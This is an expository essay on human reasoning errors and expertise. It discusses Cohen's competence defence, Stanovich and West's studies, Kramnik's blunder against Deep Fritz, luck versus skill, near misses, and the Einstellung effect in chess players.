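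L. Jonathan Cohen defended human reasoning by comparing it with grammar. A fluent speaker sometimes says something ungrammatical because she is tired or loses track of the sentence, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know her own language. Linguists separate her competence, the set of rules she has absorbed, from her performance. Cohen held that errors of reasoning are likewise performance errors, and that no experiment could show the underlying competence to be faulty.

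Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, lays out Cohen's argument for that last claim. Cohen holds that a theory of how people ought to reason must draw its evidence from their immediate, untutored intuitions about particular inferences. A psychological theory of competence relies on the same intuitions and organizes them in the same way. Cohen concludes that the two theories must agree, so any gap between how people reason and how they ought to reason must come from performance rather than competence.

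The errors don't look like lapses. In a problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four envelopes show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People have to say which ones to turn over to check the rule that every envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In one group of 128 university students given a problem of this form, five got it right.

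If the other 123 had merely been careless, they should have left out the vowel about as often as the odd number. Instead, Stich reports that the two dominant wrong answers are the vowel with the even number and the vowel alone. People who make a slip also usually recognise it when shown, but when the experimenters uncovered an overlooked card that broke the rule, many people agreed that it did and still insisted that they had only needed to see the first card.

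The error rate depends on the content of the rule. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people chose correctly. If the errors came from lapses of attention, it would be odd for them to fall from 96 per cent to 8 per cent because the rule mentioned stamps. People may have had the ability all along, but they behaved more like the patterned agent, handling one type of case well and failing on another.

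### The correlation test

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West argued that if each error is a momentary lapse, a person's errors on one task should not predict her errors on another. To test this across many kinds of reasoning, they gave students Wason's problem along with several other tasks. In one, students judged whether a plainly false conclusion followed logically from its premises, as in "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." In another, they chose between two cars when a large survey of owners favored one and a friend's emotional story favored the other.

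In two studies, scores on different tasks were related, with correlations mostly between 0.25 and 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, reports that among four of the tasks, all but one of the pairwise correlations were significant at the 0.001 level. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, concluded that performance errors play only a minor part in the gap between people's reasoning and the accepted norms.

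That conclusion is probably right, but the correlations don't establish it, because people may differ in how often they lapse. Suppose half the students get a random 10 per cent of questions wrong on every task and the other half get a random 30 per cent wrong, though all the questions are equally hard and no student misunderstands anything. With ten questions per task, the scores on any two tasks would still have a correlation of 0.40, which is at the top of the range that Stanovich and West found. The correlations therefore refute only the claim that everyone lapses at the same rate. To show that the errors aren't lapses, one needs to know whether people give the same wrong answer when asked again, and the concentration of errors in Wason's problem is better evidence on that point.

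When scores on two tasks correlate at 0.40, they share about 16 per cent of their variation. Random error in the scores lowers the measured correlation, so the true overlap is larger, but doing badly on one task is still a poor guide to whether a particular student will fail another.

Another reply is that the problems were too hard for some of the students. Stanovich and West combined 527 students' scores on seven tasks and compared them with their results on the SAT, the American college admission test, which they used as a measure of mental capacity. The correlation was 0.547. They treat limited capacity as a separate explanation from performance error, because an error due to limited capacity would recur if the person took the test again. Cohen's defence, as Stich presents it, counts limits of memory among the causes of faulty performance. On that broader meaning, part of what Stanovich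 and West found supports Cohen. The support is only partial, because some students with the lowest SAT scores gave the right answers, and overconfidence in one's own knowledge had almost no relation to SAT scores.

Sometimes people may seem to make the same error reliably because the experimenters have the wrong answer. Stanovich and West assume that people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the correct norm for it, so they checked how the more able students answered. On most tasks those students gave the standard answer, but Hitchcock describes two exceptions. Assuming that other people share one's opinions, which psychologists had treated as a bias, turned out to be a reasonable strategy. Better reasoners were also more likely to ignore certain background frequencies that the textbook calculation requires, and Hitchcock thinks Stanovich doesn't explain this result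 satisfactorily.

Cohen could accept all of these results. If people reliably reason in a way the norms forbid, he would say the norms need revising. No experiment could then count against human competence, but this defence no longer depends on errors being random, which made the comparison with slips of the tongue persuasive.

Stich challenges the assumption that everyone has the same competence. Speakers of French and Korean have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in how they reason, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them. Judging each person by her own rules would make any foolish inference acceptable as long as she made it consistently, and judging everyone by the majority's rules would make any popular foolish inference acceptable. Stich would instead defer to experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.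 *Reason and Rationality* discusses the pessimistic view, which Cohen opposed, that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb that mislead them in predictable ways.

### Kramnik's missed mate

On 27 November 2006, the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, played the second game of a match in Bonn against the program Deep Fritz. He had a good position for most of the game and could have forced a draw with his 34th move. Instead he moved his queen to e3, picked up his cup and was about to leave the stage when the program's operator moved the white queen to h7, beside Kramnik's king, and gave checkmate. A beginner can learn to spot that checkmate one move ahead.

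ChessBase's same-day report, *Man vs machine shocker* (2006), says Kramnik had half an hour left and had thought for a few minutes before the move, though it also suggests he had been playing a little too fast. At the press conference he said he hadn't felt tired and couldn't explain the mistake beyond calling it "some kind of blackout". ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006) quotes him as saying it had never happened to him before.

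Most people would call this a slip. Kramnik knew that a protected queen next to a trapped king is checkmate, and he would have seen it on nearly any other day. Champions before him had made similar mistakes. ChessBase's *Blunders in chess* (2006) includes a 1956 game in which Tigran Petrosian, one of the most solid players in chess history, left his queen where his opponent could take it. If the best players blunder this badly once in several thousand games, one of them will eventually do it in a public match against a computer.

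Kramnik's blunder wasn't a slip in the strict sense of a good plan carried out wrongly, because he played the move he meant to play. He said he had calculated the line at move 29 and rechecked it after every move since. Someone who rechecks a calculation tends to follow the same path through it, so these checks were far from independent. If they had been independent, each with a one-in-100 chance of missing the mate, he would have missed it five times running about once in ten billion attempts. Either way, a passing lapse doesn't explain very well why he missed the mate each time.

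Alexander Roshal, a trainer and the editor of a Russian chess magazine, thought Kramnik missed the mate because the pattern was unfamiliar. Grandmasters recognise most mating threats without calculating because they have seen them so often. Here, a knight on f8, at the far edge of the board, protected the queen. Roshal told ChessBase that this arrangement is extremely rare, and that Kramnik would have seen the threat at once if the knight had been on g5 or f6. Shahade (2006), in *Kramnik Misses Mate in One*, notes that backward knight moves are known to be hard to see, and a knight on f8 guards h7 backwards. If this explanation is right, Kramnik would probably miss the same mate in another game, and other grandmasters might miss it too.

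The evidence on whether other players missed the blunder is mixed. ChessBase said that a grandmaster commentating in Bonn hadn't noticed it either. A reader who had been listening to the broadcast replied that the commentator Yasser Seirawan saw it immediately and began shouting. Another reader, with a high rating in fast online games, admitted he had missed it. Anyone who looks at the position now knows there is a mate to find, so hindsight bias makes it hard to judge how visible it was.

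ChessBase also printed several objections to Roshal's comparison. One reader pointed out that Kramnik could have captured a knight on g5 or f6, which would have given him another reason not to move his queen. John-Paul Wallace, an international master, accepted that the pattern was rare but thought that the way the knight arrived mattered more. It reached f8 by recapturing a piece, which gave the move an obvious purpose. Wallace thought that if it had moved there without taking anything, Kramnik would have asked what it was doing and found the mate instantly. Other readers suggested that Kramnik had seen White playing for a draw and had stopped looking for anything else.

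Wallace's explanation is the most convincing of these because it accounts for Kramnik's repeated examination of the capture. He had an explanation for the capture each time, so he had no reason to look for a second one. This would also be a patterned failure, but unlike Roshal's, it would recur when a threat comes with an innocent-looking capture, regardless of where the knight stands.

An earlier game seems to offer some support for a pattern. *The blunders of Kramnik, Petrosian and Reshevsky* notes that Kramnik also blundered on move 34 when he first played Deep Fritz, in 2002, and that the program had a queen and knight then too. Nobody thinks the move number mattered. The queen and knight are a more plausible link, but people noticed both similarities the same way, by comparing two bad moves afterwards. The earlier blunder also had a different result, since it lost him a knight but didn't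 allow mate.

A proper test would need many strong players and many positions. Half the positions would have the knight on f8, and half would have it on a more usual square where Black couldn't take it. In half of each group, the knight would arrive by a capture. Players should miss more mates with the knight on f8 if Roshal is right, and more after captures if Wallace is right. If neither the square nor the capture made a difference, a plain oversight would look more likely.

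## Whether past success shows skill

Kramnik's record clearly shows skill, because he had faced strong opponents for years under fixed rules, in a game where luck rarely decides who wins. Few people in other trades have a record like that. An investor or a general may have only a handful of results, all of them partly due to chance. If chance produced a good record, the failure that ends it is to be expected and does not mean that skill has broken down.

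### How luck imitates skill

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. The chance of getting all ten right is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or one in 1,024, so on average one person will have a perfect score and ten more will get nine right. The person with the perfect score has no better chance than anyone else of guessing the eleventh toss. But someone who didn't know about the other 1,023 people would find her record very impressive.

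How strongly a perfect record suggests skill depends on how common the skill is. Suppose some people can predict coin tosses with 80 per cent accuracy. Such a person has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of getting ten in a row right, which is 110 times the chance for someone who is guessing. If one person in ten had this skill, someone with a perfect score would be 92 per cent likely to have it. If only one in 1,000 had it, the probability would be about 10 per cent.

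In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise as superior performance that the expert can reproduce, partly because outcomes nearly always include some luck, especially in small samples. They also warn against judging experts by how well they reason, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything.

Unskilled people rarely do well for long at guessing coin tosses. In much professional work, however, nearly everyone succeeds nearly every time, so a clean record is weak evidence of skill. For example, if a competent surgeon loses one patient in 100 in a routine operation and a poor surgeon loses two, at least 98% of either surgeon's patients survive.

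| Operations | Chance of no deaths, competent surgeon | Chance of no deaths, poor surgeon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 21 |

A competent surgeon is less than three times as likely as a less competent one to perform 100 operations without a death. A run of 300 would be much stronger evidence of skill, but 19 out of 20 competent surgeons would have lost a patient by then.

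### Regression to the mean

People who do exceptionally well on one occasion usually do less well on the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the top performers in any group tend to have been both skilled and lucky, and only the skill carries over.

Imagine a company whose salespeople average 100 sales a year. Their skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 sales, and each person's luck varies from year to year by the same amount. If both follow a bell curve, the best forecast for next year is

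next year = average + r × (this year − average)

where r is skill² divided by (skill² + luck²), using the two standard deviations. Here r is 100/200, or 0.5. Someone who sold 130 this year should sell about 115 next year, and someone who sold 70 should sell about 85. If luck varied twice as much, r would be 0.2, and the forecast for the star would be only 106.

A manager who doesn't know this will see a top performer's results fall and look for a cause, such as complacency. If she also shouted at the person who sold 70, she will conclude that shouting works. Kahneman found this belief among flight instructors in the Israeli air force, who had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre and better after a reprimand for a bad one. The same pattern would have tended to appear even if the instructors had said nothing.

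Regression also shows roughly how bad a result has to be before it needs explaining. In the example, there is a 95% chance that the star's sales next year will be between about 91 and 139. A drop to 95 would be ordinary for someone of her probable ability, but if her sales dropped to 60, the manager should find out what changed.

Most people don't make this allowance when they predict. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein ask for a guess at the final grade average of Julie, a university student who could read fluently at age four. The grade that comes to mind is about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average. Similarly, if people expect a professional to repeat a few brilliant years, an ordinary next year looks like a failure.

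### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and his co-author, the psychologist Gary Klein, expected to disagree about whether to trust experts' intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt certain. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions under great time pressure by recognising the kind of fire they were facing.

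Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuitive skill develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what happens next. People must also have an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions when they watch for infection, because the signs are real and the nurses see enough sick babies to learn them. Some nurses could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of the signs hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

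Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. An investor can therefore check his picks against prices every day for thirty years and learn very little about which share to buy. With enough investors, a few will still have excellent records by chance, just as someone in a large crowd will guess ten coin tosses correctly. Kahneman and Klein say that such people are prone to an "illusion of skill", and that finance offers many examples.

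An environment can be regular and still involve chance. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the best bets reliably improve her chances, so she can learn to find them. In weakly regular environments, people can learn something, but they tend to apply it inconsistently, and a simple formula often does better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with such formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the rest showed no difference.

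The first condition, a regular environment, has a weakness because people often infer whether it holds from the result it should explain. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this as a sign that such events are unpredictable, though they admit that nobody could be sure of this when Tetlock began. But if the experts' failure shows that an environment is irregular, its irregularity can't also explain why they failed. The stock market is a better example because there is an independent reason to expect prices to be unpredictable.

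The conditions apply to tasks, not to whole professions. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had found expertise, including livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and others in which experienced people did poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a firm and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical.

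A good record on one task can therefore make someone confident about a related task that he has never learned. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, and then feel equally sure that its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein argue that he can't tell from his confidence which judgment is sound, because a correct intuition and a baseless one feel the same.

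Sometimes the environment is regular but the person has had no chance to learn the part that matters. Kahneman and Klein's example is a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Experienced firefighters are skilled, and fires in buildings follow physical laws, but nobody on the crew has seen this kind of fire. If it looks like an ordinary fire, their failure will be surprising in the full sense.

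### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if its feedback misleads. Chess is a kind environment because a player who misjudges a position usually finds out within an hour.

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he gave them the disease himself because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

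The physician is a harder case than the stock picker because luck doesn't explain his record. His predictions came true repeatedly, and he could have reproduced them in front of witnesses. But he lacked the ability they seemed to show, because touching the patients made the predictions come true. Counting successes can rule out chance, but it can't show what produced the successes. To discover that, somebody would have had to compare patients he had touched with similar patients he hadn't.

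Much professional work lies between kind and wicked because feedback is missing. The hospital nurses who noticed none of their own medication errors, for example, had good reason to think they had made none.

### Near misses

A record can also mislead because people count lucky escapes as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one. Only the manager whose mission failed received significantly different ratings.

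This resembles the surgery experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, in which people judged the same decision more harshly after the patient died. But people who read about a near miss can see how close it came to failure, and Dillon and Tinsley's participants still gave the manager almost full credit.

Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether near misses lead people to take more risk. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data about failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group tended to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

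That choice can be reasonable. Suppose a team thinks a procedure is equally likely to fail 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, so it estimates the risk at 30 per cent. Three uses without a failure are much more likely at the lower rate (73 per cent against 13 per cent), so the team should lower its estimate to about 16 per cent. But if the team already knows that the rate is 30 per cent, three uses without a failure shouldn't change its estimate.

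Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation, but concluded that people felt less danger without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. Someone who still puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent, but worries less about it because nothing happened last time, hasn't learned anything from the escape.

Professional knowledge of risk doesn't seem to help much. According to the Newswise press release *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, on a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters both chose less flood insurance after a near miss, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

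The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that they are safe, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People who see how close they came to harm are more likely to take precautions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study that found NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance.

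Evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina, some of whom had evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. These people had taken precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, whereas Dillon and Tinsley were interested in people who had taken a risk and escaped harm, so both results can be right. But participants in the flood and hurricane studies were responding to imaginary hazards, and people may be more careful with their own houses.

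Some narrow escapes show skill, and anyone reviewing a record should separate them from those that were luck. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) does this by excluding last-minute heroic rescues and studying only good outcomes that depended on chance. A pilot who recovers from a stall has shown some skill, but one who forgets a checklist item that happens not to matter has only been lucky. If forgetting the item leads to an accident one time in 20, a pilot can forget it ten times and still have about a 60 per cent chance of having no accident.

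### Competence and suitable situations

Even if a person has a long record of success that luck can't explain, and the feedback they received was accurate, it may still be unclear whether a later failure counts against their skill.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Like other dispositions, it shows only under certain conditions, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts: an underlying ability, proper shape and a suitable situation. An archer keeps her underlying ability even when she is asleep, but for the complete competence she must also be awake and sober, with enough light and not too much wind. If she misses in a gale, she still has the ability but lacks a suitable situation.

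On this account, a success needn't come from skill either. A gust might blow a skilled archer's well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blow it back, so that it hits the target, but her skill isn't why it hit. Sosa calls a success "apt" only when competence explains it.

Philosophers often test such accounts on a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country and points out a barn to his son. He has good eyesight, and it really is a barn. But unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to have picked the only real one. Most philosophers who discuss the case say he doesn't know it is a barn.

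If Henry points to one of the fronts a mile later, he will be wrong, after a lifetime of being right about barns. Sosa's account explains this failure well. Henry's ability hasn't changed. He can recognise barns in places where things that look like barns nearly always are barns, and he has strayed into a place where they aren't.

It is harder to say whether Henry's success shows skill. Sosa holds that Henry's belief about the real barn is apt, which gives him a basic kind of knowledge, but not the reflective kind that requires understanding his own reliability. John Greco, who also explains knowledge through abilities, says that Henry can't tell barns from other things in that district, so his success there isn't due to ability. Both accept that abilities depend on conditions, but they disagree about whether Henry is still in the right ones, and the definition of competence doesn't settle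 the disagreement.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Laplace, if something has happened on each of the n days observed, the chance that it happens tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 days of being fed, the chicken should put the chance of being fed the next day at 101/102, or about 99 per cent. By this rule, the chicken should be most confident of being fed on the morning it is killed.

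The chicken also seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since the man's arrival was a valid cue every day and feedback followed within minutes. Yet those 100 days gave it no evidence about whether the man planned to kill it. A farmer who keeps chickens as pets feeds them every day, and so does a farmer who is fattening them for a fixed date, until that date. Each breakfast was equally likely under both explanations, so a thousand more would not have helped the chicken tell which was true.

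We can't excuse the chicken as we excused Henry, by saying that it was competent on ordinary days and met an unsuitable one. Fake barns are not a normal part of the countryside, but the farmer was feeding the chicken in order to slaughter it. If we limit its competence to "days when the man brings food", its record is perfect only because we have left out every day on which it could be wrong.

### Where a skill ends

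Anyone can use the same trick to protect a human expert. The pharmacist's defender can say that her skill was dispensing the liquid at 20 mg per millilitre, so dispensing from the new, stronger bottle was outside it. If she had misread an old bottle in poor light, he could add good lighting to the conditions. If he added a condition after every failure, no failure would count against her, and he could call her skilled whatever her results.

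Sosa decides which situations are suitable for a skill by the interests of the community that relies on it. Rain is suitable for drivers because people need drivers who can cope with it, whereas nobody needs archers who can shoot in a hurricane. By this standard the change of bottle was a suitable situation, because manufacturers change their products and patients rely on pharmacists to notice. These interests are vague, though, and after an accident the people involved have strong reasons to remember them differently.

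Writing the range down beforehand removes some of that freedom. Aviation authorities license pilots for particular types of aircraft, and airlines set the minimum visibility in which a crew may land. A failure within those limits counts against the crew or its training, whatever anybody says later. An expert could still protect her record by claiming a very narrow range, but employers could see before hiring her that she was promising less.

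An expert can also help to locate the boundary of her skill by recognising when she has reached it. Kahneman and Klein say that one sign of real expertise is the ability to notice when a case is abnormal. They observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. Sosa describes a similar ability in a hunter, who must choose which shots to take as well as shoot straight. A hunter who misses a shot she should have declined may have poor judgment despite excellent aim.

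Treating these as two skills answers much of the objection. A defender may say that an unusual situation lay outside someone's first skill, but must still say whether that person could have noticed it was unusual. The pharmacist could have noticed by reading the label, so her failure counts against her skill at checking, even if it doesn't count against her arithmetic.

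## How a familiar situation triggers the wrong response

Skilled people make many of their decisions by recognising what kind of situation they are in and knowing from experience what to do. This usually serves them well, but it can fail badly when a situation looks like a familiar type but is actually a different one. For example, a pharmacist may not read the small print on a new bottle because she thinks she already recognises it.

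### Deciding by recognition

Klein and his colleagues asked fire commanders to review emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders insisted that they hadn't weighed alternatives, and they had rarely compared even two options. Klein explains their decisions using his four-step "recognition-primed decision" model, set out in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993).

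1. The commander takes in the cues, such as where the smoke is, and judges whether the situation is familiar. If it isn't, he looks for more information.
2. If it is familiar, he recognises it as a typical case of some kind. He then knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what people normally do.
3. He takes the first typical action that comes to mind and imagines carrying it out in this particular building.
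4. If it would work, he does it. If he foresees a problem he modifies the action, and if he can't fix it he moves on to the next most typical one.

In the simplest cases, the decision-maker skips the third step and acts. He also stops looking once he finds an action that would work, so he may never find out whether there was a better one.

Klein had expected fire commanders to compare a fire with particular earlier fires, but they could seldom name one. Their experience had merged into a sense of what is typical, which makes recognition fast but leaves out whatever was unusual about each fire.

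One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. Through a basement window he saw a fire in the laundry chute, assumed it had just started, and sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that the fire had already passed them. He walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realised the fire had reached the top floor. He called for a second unit and switched his crews to searching for people. Everyone got out, but the building was gutted.

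His first judgment was wrong, but it led him to expect that his crews could get above the fire, and they soon told him they couldn't. Klein treats expectations as a check on recognition, since a person whose expectations aren't met may have misread the situation. The check only works if the misreading leads to something visibly unexpected. The pharmacist saw nothing unexpected, because the bottle was the usual one, the volume was 5 ml and the patient took the medicine home.

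Mental simulation is a second check, but it relies on the same knowledge that people used to recognise the situation. Klein and colleagues discuss an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an off-course Libyan airliner that had seemed about to land and then turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that. When he couldn't, he concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate and ordered his fighters to force it down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy even in retrospect. Still, the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one.

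Recognition seems to be common even in difficult cases. Among urban fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience, Klein's team classed 80 per cent of decisions, including trivial ones, as based on recognition. In a second study, which covered only command decisions in unusual incidents, the figure was 58 per cent for experts and 46 per cent for novices. These figures come from people's accounts of their own thinking, and Klein accepts that he can't rule out that the commanders made comparisons unconsciously.

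### Strong but wrong rules

Reason called a rule "strong but wrong" when it has a long record of success but a person applies it to a case where it doesn't hold.

A children's riddle in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* produces a similar error in a few seconds. Someone asks a series of questions with the answers "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then asks what the white of an egg is called. Nearly everyone says "yolk". They know the yolk is yellow, but "yolk" rhymes with the earlier answers and goes with "egg", while the technical term, "albumen", is rare. Reason thinks most errors have this form. When people lack something they need for a correct response, such as attention or knowledge, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, which he considers a sensible way to guess.

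Strong habits also cause slips. In about 40 per cent of the absent-minded slips that Reason describes, the person carries out an intact routine from some other activity, as the Welsh bus driver did. A timely reminder would have stopped him. Telling people to concentrate won't help when they apply a strong but wrong rule, because they believe it is the right one. The Josie King Foundation describes errors of this type as very difficult to overcome.

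*Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a teaching outline from the University of New Mexico, lists four headings from Reason's 1990 scheme for the misapplication of good rules, and all four fit the pharmacist.

- *First exceptions.* People are especially likely to misapply a rule the first time it fails, because they have never had a reason to doubt it. Hers failed for the first time on the day of the delivery.
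- *Countersigns and nonsigns.* A countersign is a cue that the rule doesn't apply, and a nonsign is a cue with no bearing on it. The new figure was a countersign, but it was in small print on a bottle that otherwise looked right.
- *Informational overload.* Someone with a queue at the counter and a ringing phone is more likely to miss a countersign.
- *Rule strength.* The more often a rule has worked, the less closely a situation has to match it before people use it.

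The problem gets worse over time as the rule gets stronger. A trainee who had dispensed the liquid twice might well have checked the label, because her rule wouldn't yet have been strong enough to make checking seem pointless.

### Luchins and the water jugs

An investigator can't easily tell from an accident whether a habit caused the error, because nobody can rerun the accident with a person who lacks the habit. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins made that comparison with arithmetic problems. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give some of his figures. People imagined three jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and had to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off enough to fill the first one, and then fill the smallest one twice:

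127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After five problems that they could solve by the same method, people had to measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is much shorter. More than 80 per cent of the participants used the old method, according to the review of these experiments in *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008).

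That result alone is not very worrying, because the old method gave the right answer and people had no reason to look for another. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for instance, the old method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Sixty-four per cent of the people who had practised the old method failed, and many said the problem had no solution. Only 5 per cent failed in a group that had skipped the five practice problems.

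Luchins's experiment is the classic demonstration of the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set or attitude. Extra practice made his participants worse at a subtraction that nearly everyone else could do. But they had practiced for only a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how years of experience affect people.

### How much a familiar solution costs an expert

Chess players come to an experiment with their habits already formed. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma gave six players positions with a familiar, fairly good solution and a less familiar but better one. They gave the familiar solution 67 per cent of the time and the better one only 11 per cent of the time. Six other players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better solution 69 per cent of the time.

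Bilalić and colleagues thought this evidence was incomplete. In another of his experiments, Saariluoma had asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further. His players were also fairly weak, and he hadn't checked whether those who missed a solution were capable of finding it.

In their own first experiment, players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. The position contained a "smothered mate", in which a player gives up the queen to make the opponent block his own king's escape, and then checkmates with a knight. Young players all learn this pattern. The smothered mate took five moves, but a less familiar checkmate took only three. Players who missed the shorter one then saw the same position with a bishop moved to rule out the smothered mate.

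All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, as did three of the six international masters, who are one level below, and two of the eleven masters. None of the eleven candidate masters found it. Every player who had missed it found it once the bishop had moved. They had the necessary knowledge but couldn't use it while the familiar solution was on the board.

To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the version without the smothered mate and looked for the skill level at which they did about as well as the experts had done on the version with it. They then repeated the comparison with four other problems, giving players five minutes to find the best move. In the table, each weaker group is three standard deviations of chess skill below the stronger group beside it. The top group in the four later problems also included grandmasters.

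| Stronger group, with the familiar solution | Weaker group, without it | First problem (stronger, weaker) | Four later problems (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | Class A players | 50%, 63% | 92%, 91% |
| Masters | Class B players | 18%, 13% | 69%, 66% |
| Candidate masters | Class C players (average) | 0%, 0% | 35%, 47% |

Three standard deviations are 600 rating points, so the weaker player would normally have almost no chance against the stronger one. The results on the first problem are weak support for such a precise figure. Each weaker group had eight players, so 13 per cent is one person, and two scores of zero match only because scores can't go below zero. The four later problems are better evidence because their scores are well above zero and the scores in the first two pairs are nearly equal.

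These failures surprised other strong players. The researchers showed twelve of them both solutions of the first problem and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. The twelve predicted 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the real figures were 50, 18 and 0. One of them said that no master would miss it. But they had already seen the answer, so hindsight bias probably made the shorter mate look easier to them than it was.

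### Where the players looked

The players who missed the shorter mate kept looking after they found the first solution. All of them said they were trying to find something quicker, and they searched for about as long as the players who found it, typically seven to ten seconds.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) summarises a later experiment in which researchers recorded the eye movements of candidate masters. None of the players who saw the version with the smothered mate found the shorter solution, while all of those who saw the version without it did. The first group reported that they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter solution. When the researchers told them afterwards that the shorter solution had been there, one player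 said that was impossible and that this must have been a different problem.

Bilalić and colleagues propose that recognition reinforces itself. When people recognise a situation, they activate knowledge about how to deal with it, which directs their attention to the features it covers. Because those features fit the knowledge, people become more confident that they have recognised the situation correctly. They believe throughout that they are considering it with an open mind.

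The smothered mate can keep distracting players even after it is removed from the position. Players who went straight to the version without it solved the problem in 37 seconds on average. Similar players who had first struggled with the other version took 78 seconds, even though they had already studied almost the same position.

The eye movements fit the proposed circle, but they don't prove it. Bilalić and McLeod report tracking five players. People may also keep looking at a solution because they can't think of anything else, in which case their gaze would be a result of the block and not its cause.

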